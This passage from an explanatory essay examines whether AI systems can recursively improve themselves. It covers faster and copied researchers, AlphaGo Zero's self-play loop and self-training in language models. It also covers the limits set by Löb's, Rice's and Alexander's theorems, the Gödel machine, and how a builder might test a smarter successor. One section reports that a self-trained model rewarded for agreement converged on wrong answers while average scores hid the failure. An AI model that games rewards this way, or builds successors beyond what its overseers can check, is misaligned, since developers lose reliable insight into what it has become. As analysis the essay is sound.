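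However, a training run is itself a computation, so faster chips would speed up both the AI researcher and its training runs. If the researcher is faster because it uses a larger share of the chips, the training runs may be slower. Waiting for results is therefore less of a fixed limit in AI research than in growing crystals, for example.

Loosemore and Goertzel thought that slow experiments would not be a serious obstacle. They argued that companies complain about good researchers being scarce and expensive, not about nature being too slow, and that it would be a strange coincidence if science had run out of talent and of faster ways to experiment at the same time. More or cleverer researchers would therefore find some of those faster ways. This is a good reason to expect experiments to speed up somewhat, but it doesn't show that they could keep up with a thousandfold increase in thinking.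 Hutter noted that a mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought. There may be a limit to how much it can do with each one.

### Copies

Every human expert has to learn from scratch, but once one AI has become an expert, its owners can copy it and have a team of experts at once. This was central to Loosemore and Goertzel's case. They added that if the first such system needed a world-class supercomputer, people might build hundreds of suitable machines within a couple of years, but not a million.

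One defence, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, imagines replacing a leading laboratory's few hundred researchers with over 100,000 times as many automated ones, working at ten or more times human speed. It forecasts that they could improve algorithms by a factor of at least 100,000 in a year. That would take a decade at the existing rate, which the essay estimates at about threefold a year. So even on this optimistic forecast, a workforce more than 100,000 times as large would speed up progress only about tenfold.

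Some of the loss comes from coordination, since copies have to divide up the work and wait for one another's results. Loosemore and Goertzel thought that AI research splits into enough separate problems to keep many copies busy. Hutter, however, saw no clear link between the number of individuals making a decision and its intelligence, although larger societies invent more and an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant.

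Copies also share blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw one time in five. Five reviewers who make mistakes independently will all miss it about once in 3,000 times, but five copies with the same gap in their training will all miss it one time in five. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the copies different data, tools or instructions, but the more the copies differ, the less they share of what made the original useful.

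### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

More speed and more copies leave the underlying system as it was. Self-training changes the system, and AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example. Its network looks at a Go position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Training then repeats these steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far in the search, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The moves it explores most often get the highest probabilities in a new list, π.
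2. **Play.** The program picks its moves from π and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, *z*.
3. **Train.** Adjustments to the network bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.
4. **Test.** The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent of them.

The third step reduces this quantity, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings:

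(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

The first part is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second part is a sum over every possible move *a*, and is smallest when the network's first guess matches the search result.

The loop works because looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to guess something close to that better move, so the next search starts from a better guess and finds an even better move. In the final tests, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, and 5,185 with search.

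AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in the first three days. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that nobody had known. But it was slow to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn. A system that trains itself can evidently pass human level without learning skills in the order humans do.

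The rules of Go make all this possible because they determine exactly what position follows from any move and who wins every finished game. The program can therefore look ahead without interacting with the outside world, and the results of games correct the network when its estimates are wrong. The designers still had to choose the rules with some care, because human scoring methods don't always give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. Training used a scoring system that does.

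People designed AlphaGo Zero's training loop, and the program never changed it. Yudkowsky made the same point in his MIRI reply to Chollet, where he treated the program as evidence that ability can grow fast without an AI rewriting itself. He then asked why general problem-solving should be so different from Go, since humanity also taught itself ("we didn't learn from aliens"). But humanity had an outside test for many of its ideas, such as whether a crop grew or a bridge stood. Where people had no such test, as in much of early medicine, they repeated the same mistakes for centuries.

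### Self-training in language models

Mathematics and programming come closest to Go in this respect. A language model can make many attempts at a problem while a program checks the answers, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Selecting among attempts serves the same purpose as search in Go. *CPMobius* (2026) notes that the supply of checkable problems limits this method, and that new problems become more expensive to produce as models overtake human experts in specialised fields.

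Models can also write the problems they train on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Absolute Zero and R-Zero, systems in which a single base model learns both to write problems and to solve them, with no problems written by people. In R-Zero, the part that writes the problems learns to make them just hard enough to challenge the part that solves them. A later system, Agent0, extends the approach from reasoning problems to tasks that involve tools.

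*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) investigated what keeps a loop like this working. The model wrote short Python programs and then tried to predict what each would print. At the start, it was right about 14 per cent of the time. In some runs, an automatic filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same output when run twice. Depending on the run, the model earned rewards either for correct predictions or just for agreeing with itself across 16 attempts.

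With the filter, accuracy rose to 71 per cent when the model was rewarded for correct predictions, and to 67 per cent when it was rewarded only for agreement among its 16 attempts. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent with either reward. The model had begun to write programs with no single right output, so it learned nothing useful even when rewarded for correct predictions. When it was rewarded for agreement, its attempts came to agree almost perfectly on wrong answers, an extreme case of shared blind spots.

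Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every expression has one definite value. Accuracy started at about 53 per cent. Without the filter, rewarding correct answers kept it roughly level, while rewarding agreement lowered it to 38 per cent in one run and 18 per cent in another. So a self-training loop can avoid losing accuracy without anyone checking every answer, but some part of it must depend on the facts.

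A partial failure of the filter was harder to notice. In runs that rewarded agreement, letting through 5 per cent of the programs that had failed the check widened the gap between agreement and accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40 per cent, the model's performance on its training task had collapsed, but its average over a wider set of tests still looked close to normal, so a builder that watched only the average would have missed the failure. Even the runs with a complete filter eventually levelled off, because the model ran out of new kinds of problem to set. In Go self-play, by contrast, the opponent automatically gets harder as the player improves.

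Another possible limit is that the training only makes a model more consistent. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that rewards for checkable answers mainly strengthen lines of reasoning that the original model could already sometimes produce. If a model never produces a correct solution, there is nothing to reward. AlphaGo Zero's designers avoided a similar problem by adding randomness to its choices so that it might try any legal move, but a model can't try every possible proof.

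This limit still allows large improvements. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts and a checker identifies it. Training the model to find such proofs routinely makes it far better at mathematics, even though it could in some sense already find them. The improved model may then find, once in 10,000 attempts, a proof that the original would practically never have found.

### When nothing checks the output

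No program can check the quality of an essay, a business plan or a research proposal by running it. Developers often use another model's judgments as rewards, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out that such rewards can be no better than the judge's competence. Researchers have also tried training models to evaluate the judges, and rewarding a model according to how probable it finds a supplied reference answer. *G-Zero* (2026) describes self-play for open-ended writing with no outside checker, but still treats strong filtering as essential.

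The danger of self-training is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the variety of the original data. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* traces the finding to several papers from 2024, including one by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. For example, suppose one sentence in 1,000 in the original data mentions a rare disease, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will mention the disease. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences would know nothing about the disease, and neither would any model trained only on the successor's output. Larger samples delay this loss, and keeping the original data in the training mixture largely prevents it.

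AlphaGo Zero improved even though nearly all of its training data was its own output. Its search improved on the network's guesses, the network learned from the improved moves, and the rules of Go determined who won each game. Training a model on its own output is therefore harmful only when that output is treated as correct without first being improved or tested.

### Whether faster minds are smarter minds

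One objection is that speed and copies are useful but don't produce superhuman intelligence, because a thousand ordinary researchers, each working a thousand times faster than normal, are still ordinary researchers. Chalmers stipulated that an increase in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence. Hutter argued that an explosion of speed need not be an explosion of intelligence, and noted that people are cleverer than dogs, not just faster. If a world and everyone in it sped up together, its inhabitants wouldn't notice any difference.

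Loosemore and Goertzel's case depends heavily on counting faster thought as greater intelligence. They answered the objection that an AI might find its own software too complex to improve by saying that it could build faster hardware instead. They used "intelligence explosion" to mean a rise to roughly 100 or 1,000 times the human level, and they accepted that the whole increase could come from speed of thought. They also assumed that the first AI would already be good enough to work in an AI laboratory and understand its own design. This assumption may explain how Goertzel could defend an explosion here after doubting that the first human-level systems would be smart enough to start one.

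Their argument does support the claim that such an AI would achieve far more in a given time. Whether that makes it superhuman depends on how we measure ability. If we measure it by what a system can finish in a month, a fast enough team of human-level minds would surpass any group of people at work that consists mostly of thinking. Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in the five years of the Manhattan Project, and thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. At Loosemore and Goertzel's more modest speed, a team of the same size would need just under two days, if it never had to wait for an experiment. But if we measure ability by the hardest problem a mind could solve with unlimited time, speed makes no difference, just as a dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't learn algebra.

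The builder doesn't have to be superhuman by either measure to make something that is. If ordinary researchers could find a better design in fifty years, fast copies of them could probably find it sooner, and that design could be smarter in the full sense. Anyone who accepts, as Chollet does, that civilisation will eventually create superhuman AI has little reason to deny this. A stronger objection is that people could never recognise a better design. If every copy overlooks the same flaw, extra centuries of thinking may not reveal it, and the copies would need an experiment that does.

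## Proving that a smarter successor can be trusted

Copies that share a blind spot may all approve the same bad design, and an experiment exposes a flaw only if it appears during the experiment. A mathematical proof can rule out flaws that these checks miss. A sorting program that works on a million lists may still fail on the next one, but a proof that it sorts correctly covers every possible list. A builder that could prove its successor trustworthy would have the best possible way to do task (b), telling whether the design is better, and perhaps task (c), giving the successor the intended goal. Several writers have argued that such a proof is mathematically impossible.

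### Formal systems and soundness

A proof belongs to a formal system, which has a precise language, a list of starting assumptions (axioms) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a formal system for the whole numbers, and one of its axioms is that every number has a next one. In a proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is a theorem. Checking a line doesn't require understanding what it means, so a simple program can do it.

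A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property because a system can prove false statements without contradicting itself, just as a false alibi can be free of contradictions.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a builder can verify a smarter successor's proof of a particular result even if the builder could never have found that proof. Approving the successor and all its future proofs in advance is harder, because the builder has to know that the successor's reasoning is sound.

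### Alexander's theorem

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) proved that an agent that knows this about another agent must be more intelligent than it, by a measure based on ordinals. Ordinals extend counting beyond the finite. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are followed by the first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

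Alexander represented ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. A program counts as a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those it prints:

- The program "End" stops without printing anything, so it stands for 0.
- A program that prints "End" stands for 1.
- A program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2.
- A program that prints the program for 0, then the program for 1, then the program for 2, and so on for ever, stands for ω.

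A program that prints the program for ω stands for ω + 1, and we can continue to ω + ω, ω × ω and far beyond. No program can print all the notations and nothing else, because such a program would itself be a notation by the rule. It would then have to print itself, so its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

Writing separate programs for 3, 4, 5 and so on will never get us to ω, the first infinite ordinal. We have to notice the pattern and write a loop. Alexander conjectured that each such leap takes more intelligence than the last, so he measured an agent's intelligence by the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. His agents are highly idealised. Everything they know is true, they know every logical consequence of what they know, and a computer program could list all of it. He compared such an agent to a system left in an empty room with nothing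 to do but state theorems.

One agent totally endorses another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. Knowing the code means knowing programs that list what the other agent knows. Suppose that A totally endorses B:

1. A knows B's code, so it can write a program P that prints exactly the notations B recognises.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
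3. A also knows the rule that a program printing only notations is itself a notation. So A knows that P is a notation.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those B recognises, which is B's measure. A recognises this ordinal, so A's measure must be greater than B's.

For example, if B recognises the notations for all the whole numbers and nothing more, its measure is ω. A can then recognise ω, so A's measure is at least ω + 1.

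There therefore can't be an endless chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because a descending series of ordinals always ends. For example, the first step down from ω lands on a whole number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. An agent also can't totally endorse itself, because its measure would have to be greater than itself. The logician William Reinhardt had already proved this last result in another way.

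### What the theorem implies for a builder

Alexander applied his theorem to self-improvement. A builder that designs a successor presumably knows its code, and if it wants the successor to be highly intelligent, it will design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. The builder then totally endorses the successor, and so ranks higher on Alexander's measure of intelligence. On these assumptions, no system can design a more intelligent one even once. Even if the measure is rejected, a chain of total endorsements can't go on forever. Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, but he did not claim to have ruled it out.

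However, a builder that wants a truthful successor can make one without knowing that it has succeeded. An agent that knows only basic arithmetic can copy out the axioms of set theory, the usual foundation of modern mathematics, and write a short program that lists their consequences. If the axioms are true, the program recognises far larger ordinals than its author does, which makes it more intelligent by Alexander's measure. But the author cannot prove that the program is truthful. So the theorem limits what a builder can know about a smarter successor, but doesn't stop the builder from making one.

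Training widens this gap. A builder that trains a neural network writes the training program but doesn't choose what the network will come to believe. It has the finished file and can run it and list the output, so it arguably knows the code in Alexander's sense. But that doesn't tell it whether everything on the list is true. Alexander considered the related objection that a successor will learn new things after its creation. He answered that at any moment the successor will have made only finitely many observations, and that someone could tell the builder what they were. This would let the builder know the successor's code, but the builder still wouldn't know whether the successor's output is true.

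Alexander also suggested a way around the theorem, in which two builders each write half of a successor and keep their halves secret from each other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not apply to either, and the successor might be more intelligent than both. He compared this to the Knight-Darwin law, the biological principle that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. But it seems odd for progress to depend on secrecy. If the builders showed each other their code, the successor would be the same, and they could only no longer give secrecy as the reason they did not know whether it was truthful.

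Alexander's measure also leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. An agent could be poor at recognising ordinals but excellent at medicine, engineering and AI research. So even if each builder in a chain totally endorsed its successor, and the chain therefore descended in Alexander's measure, each successor could still be better than its builder in every practical ability. Such a chain could have any finite length. Finally, the theorem covers only agents that never assert a falsehood. Alexander accepted that he could say little about agents that do, which include every existing language model.

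### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

A theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 explains why trust is so hard to prove. Let T be any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, such as "if T proves P, then P is true" for any statement P. Löb showed that T can prove this conditional only when it already proves P. Since a consistent system can't prove every statement, T can't prove all of these conditionals, which together would amount to a proof that T is sound.

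His argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P." Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Then:

1. Suppose T proves L. Since checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, T also proves that it proves L. Combining this with L, T proves P.
2. The reasoning in step 1 can be carried out inside T. So T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
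3. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then P". But that sentence is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves P.

Now let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own soundness, even for this one statement.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that takes an action only if it can prove the action safe. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. The agent knows that the successor will do something only if T proves it safe. To conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe, the agent needs to prove "if T proves an action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove that only for actions it can already prove safe.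 So it can't trust the successor with any decision it couldn't have justified itself, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that delegating is harder than approving a single action, because an agent that delegates has to vouch for every judgement the other might make.

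An agent can prove that a system weaker than its own is sound. Let T₀ be basic arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is sound, and so on. A builder that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, and that successor can approve one that reasons in T₈. The tenth successor is back to basic arithmetic, and the sequence has no weaker system for a further successor to use. "Weaker" here means only that the system proves fewer theorems, so the later agents could still be much faster and better at finding the proofs that remain.

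### Trusting an agent without predicting it

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, is an example of how people can trust a more capable system. *Vingean reflection*, an article on LessWrong, points out that Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves or Kasparov's replies. But they understood how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was searching for winning moves and was good at finding them.

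Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one can't predict. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied it in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They argued that a self-improving agent has to think about its smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't capture this, so they reviewed work on agents that reason about their successors by formal proof. They didn't expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they thought proof was the best available model of abstract reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein also gave the subject its own section in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, under the heading of highly reliable agent designs.

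Researchers have found partial ways around the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own paper contains two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and their reasoning power never falls below a chosen level. This doesn't contradict Alexander's theorem, because total endorsement includes trusting another agent's statements about ordinals, which these agents don't need to do. Other researchers replaced proof with probability, so that a system can be nearly certain of its own reliability without proving it.

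*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem beyond mathematics. It shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. It presents two logics that avoid the inconsistency but still give a plausible account of human-like knowledge and belief. The LessWrong post *seeking collaborators* describes a later research programme on the same problem. A commenter on that post suggested the more modest approach of assuming that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed, and letting the AI become very capable without rewriting that part.

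An ordinary builder may not need any of these remedies. An agent that already acts on whatever T proves takes no extra logical risk by letting a successor do the same, because if T is unsound, the agent already risks acting on false conclusions. Mathematicians similarly rely on set theory without having proved it consistent from anything safer. The Löbian obstacle arises for an agent that insists on proof before it will delegate. If the agent instead accepts the soundness of its own reasoning as a well-supported assumption, it can extend that assumption to a successor that reasons in the same way. It still has to consider whether the successor does reason that way, but that problem is unrelated to Löb's theorem.

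### The Gödel machine

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain how it works in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One works on whatever task the machine has, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial software, its possible environments and the rewards and costs it can receive. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof of a statement of this form:

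(expected reward if the machine makes this rewrite now) > (expected reward if it keeps searching)

When the searcher finds a valid proof in time, the machine makes the rewrite. The new software may include a new proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers every other rewrite that the machine might find later by continuing to search. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than searching for a better rewrite, as well as that the new program beats the old one. Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made this way is optimal if the axioms are consistent and can express the machine's goal. But it is optimal only according to those axioms, so if they describe the world wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

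A Gödel machine is hard to use. If a builder wanted to change the mixture of text used to train its successor, the builder would have to justify the change by deriving the successor's expected lifetime reward from axioms about the text, the training process and the world where the successor will work. Nobody knows how to write such axioms, let alone complete the proof. Blind search won't help much either, because there are far too many possibilities to try, as in Ashby's problem with 1,000 settings. Löb's theorem adds another difficulty when a rewrite replaces the proof searcher, because the benefit may depend on the new searcher's future proofs being correct.

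Zhang and colleagues report that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates or test results. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, studied coding agents that edit their own code, producing a branching family of modified agents. They found that an agent's score on coding tests imperfectly predicted its potential for further self-improvement, so their system also takes the agent's descendants into account. This approximates the Gödel machine's criterion of long-term benefit but doesn't prove that a change meets it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, also relies on tests.

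### Undecidable questions about successors

A separate group of arguments starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties that depend only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that, for any such property, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

No procedure can always tell whether a program is a good AI. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program X eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can do for all programs. We would take a known good AI, G, and write a new program that first runs X and then, if X stops, behaves exactly like G. The new program is a good AI if X stops and does nothing useful if X runs forever, so finding out whether it is a good AI would also tell us whether X stops.

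Zhang and colleagues used Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide in general whether a modified program is an improvement. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applied the theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time and other resources. He argued that no procedure can correctly certify every AGI and reject everything else, and that an AI therefore can't use one to certify itself or its successors. He concluded that any scheme for recursive self-improvement that depends on such certification is "ill-posed".

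But a builder doesn't need to judge every possible program. It can reject any design it doesn't understand and accept only those that pass a strict check. The check will reject some good designs, but the builder needs only one. Software engineers routinely use such checks to rule out particular classes of error, even though Rice's theorem applies to those errors too.

Majumdar's own definition creates a further problem for his proof. Rice's theorem depends on programs that might run forever. If every agent has to finish each task within a fixed budget, a certifier can let it run until the budget is used up. If the list of tasks is finite, the certifier can try them all, so the question is decidable in principle. If the list is infinite, the certifier can sample tasks and estimate the agent's average performance, although it may not be able to settle a case exactly on the borderline. The definition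 is still useful because it makes clear that a certificate means little unless it specifies the tasks it covers.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in the same way, by judging a program only on what it does within a fixed number of steps. This makes the judgement computable, but a program that behaves well for a million steps and fails on the next one will pass a million-step test. The same risk exists in testing any real system, and it predates these theorems.

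### Whether a builder must understand itself

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to find a threshold for self-improvement equivalent to von Neumann's complexity threshold. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it can introspect. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to choose useful changes, which doesn't require consciousness.

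Zhang and colleagues' construction relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use a full copy of its own code. The simplest example is a program that prints its own text. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version, which then does the same. They prove that such a program can reach any other program in a finite number of modifications. They also prove a converse, that a self-contained system that can deliberately change any part of itself must contain a description of itself and a means of reading it.

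The first of these proofs shows that the system can reach any program, but not that it could pick out a good one. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible stored texts in order, followed by a final step that installs the desired program.

The converse depends on the system being self-contained. An AI in a laboratory can read its own code and settings from a disk if someone gives it access. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case because a system that gets its code from outside is not fully autonomous. Their definition of autonomy is reasonable, but the self-improvement objection doesn't require the builder to meet it. A builder can also train a successor from scratch without simulating itself.

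One assessment is that existing language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning that they can often estimate whether they know an answer, for example, but cannot reliably correct their own reasoning. This is a good reason to give them outside feedback. The claim that they need complete self-knowledge to improve is still a conjecture.

### Yampolskiy's list of limits

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) collected many theoretical obstacles to self-improvement, including Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem. He also listed physical limits on computation, but acknowledged that we are far from reaching them. Some of the other obstacles seem more serious.

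Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" is that a system may be too complex to understand itself, and may become more so as its intelligence grows. But Chalmers's reply to Aleksander implies that a builder can train its successor without first understanding itself. Yampolskiy also argues that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving none for the results, and that this leads to an endless series of models within models. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine avoids that regress, and by Kleene's recursion theorem a program can too. The program needs extra memory and time to simulate itself, and a computer can supply both.

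In the procrastination paradox, an agent can make an improvement now or later. If it loses nothing by waiting, it may put off the improvement forever, each time with a proof that its later self can make it. An agent that benefits even slightly from having the improvement sooner doesn't have this problem.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, proved a limit on how much information a self-improving program can gain without outside input. He measured a program's information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. To reproduce the millionth program in a sequence, we need only the first program and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits, so a million generations of improvement add very little information. Yampolskiy took this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. But measured this way, AlphaGo Zero's finished network would also contain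 very little information, since anyone could regenerate it from the rules of Go, the training program and a short recipe for the random numbers. The network plays far better than any person, so a system can gain a lot of ability without much of this kind of information. The limit also doesn't apply to a builder that collects data from the world.

Yampolskiy also tried to prove directly that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can't solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution. The program could therefore solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. This argument uses "can solve" in two senses. A student who learns calculus in a course was, in one sense, capable of it from the start, but the course still made a difference. Similarly, self-improvement may not extend what a program could achieve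 with unlimited time and the freedom to change itself, but it can greatly extend what the program can do by next week.

His list also includes small errors that build up from one generation to the next, a practical danger that doesn't depend on any of these theorems.

### What a builder can still prove

The theorems rule out some kinds of certainty, since a consistent system can't prove itself sound and no test can be right about every program. People have never had these kinds of certainty about one another or their machines, but they can still tell a good engineer from a bad one. The theorems don't prevent a builder from being 99 per cent confident in a successor or from being right about it.

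Even a perfect proof would leave some doubt about how a successor behaves in the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a proof about an agent's surroundings must assume probabilities, such as how likely the agent's observations and memories are to be accurate, so its conclusion is no more reliable than an ordinary statistical calculation. Proofs in pure mathematics don't depend on these assumptions, so a builder can use them for claims about code.

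*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a way to verify changes to a system. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change and supplies a proof that it meets a fixed requirement. A small, trusted checker examines the proof and accepts or rejects the change. Nobody needs to trust the proposer, which can be much smarter than the checker. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker examines each proof as it arrives and never has to guarantee that all the proposer's future proofs will be correct.

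In Amin's example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and everything that already worked must keep working as before. One proposal lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, gives 24. The checker accepts this, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. The checker rejects it because no valid proof can exist for it. The system can also change its acceptance rules, but only if the change passes a further checker one level up.

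A builder could protect important parts of a successor in this way, including the checker itself. But the accepted proof shows only that the change breaks nothing, not that anyone will find it useful to multiply by writing (2 3 4). The builder will have to see how well its successor performs to know whether it is better.

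## Testing a system that is more capable than its tester

A tester can check some of a more capable successor's work because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Factoring RSA-129, a number published as a cryptography challenge, took new algorithms, but any computer can multiply the two factors and confirm the answer in an instant.

Formal proofs work the same way. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Nobody could read all of it, but a small program called the kernel can check every step. Programmers have written separate versions of the kernel in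 several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

Chip Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that it is easier to see who won a chess game than to judge a single move. Seeing who won requires looking at only one sequence of moves, while a good move has to hold up against every possible reply. Claims tend to be easy to check when a single example settles them and hard when they cover a huge number of cases. A tester can easily confirm that a successor has factored a particular number, but it is much harder to confirm that the successor is better at designing AI systems and has no serious hidden fault, because that claim covers situations nobody has tried.

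Sometimes the outcome would show whether a successor's proposal was good, but it comes too late. If the successor proposes a twenty-year plan for an economy, the builder has to choose a plan now, without waiting twenty years to see how it goes. Research directions have the same problem, and a laboratory that follows one may never learn what the others would have yielded. Even modest tasks can take a lot of work to check. Huyen notes that anyone can reject a book summary that is gibberish, but to find the mistakes in a fluent one you might have to read the book.

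### Testing version N+1

In an early online debate about self-improvement, one participant suggested that version N of an AI could write version N+1, test it on a virtual machine, fix the bugs, and only then shut itself down and start up its successor. The model for this was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. If Lenat could see that EURISKO was going wrong and fix it, then version N could do the same for version N+1. (Someone else asked what evidence there was that EURISKO had ever accomplished anything, since only Lenat had seen the source code.)

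A critic answered that this kind of testing suits many purposes but not self-improvement. N+1's most important ability is creating N+2. Testing that ability requires having N+1 create N+2, then testing whether N+2 can create N+3, and so on without end.

The first participant replied that N could give N+1 other programming tasks that N finds difficult but whose solutions it can check. Abilities tend to be correlated, so a system that does well on these tasks will probably also be good at writing its own successor. N could also ask N+1 for insight into puzzles that N had failed to solve but suspected a more intelligent system could.

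This reply deals with the endless series. The builder can also have N+1 train an N+2, then score N+2 on tasks that N can check. This requires an extra training run, but it directly measures a good part of the ability in question. How closely different abilities are correlated remains uncertain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that excellent performance on one type of task can't justify conclusions about broad ability. For instance, beating the human average on IQ tests doesn't show that a language model has human-level general intelligence. Similarly, in experiments on the Huxley-Gödel machine, an agent's coding score was only an imperfect guide to its potential for further self-improvement, which is the ability that matters here.

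Conversely, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a capable system may fail at something that looks easy, and that the failure alone doesn't show it lacks general intelligence. For example, AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn a trick that beginners pick up early. A builder that rejects every candidate that fails at an easy-looking task could therefore reject its best one.

*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) proposes a test in which the tester doesn't need to solve or mark anything. Let B be the weaker system and A the stronger. B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or A pretending to be B, and then guesses which it was. If B is right hardly more than half the time, A counts as at least as intelligent as B. If A can also recognise B's attempts to pretend to be A, A counts as strictly more intelligent. B only has to judge whether something resembles B, which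 it should be well placed to do. But a highly intelligent system that was bad at imitation would fail, and a system that passed might be ahead of B only in ways that don't help it design anything. Mitropolsky's proof that the ranking is consistent (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C) covers only a special class of systems and a modified version of the test.

### Verifiers from strongest to weakest

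A verifier is whatever determines whether a result is accepted. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, ranks verifiers by how reliable they are for a system that is improving itself.

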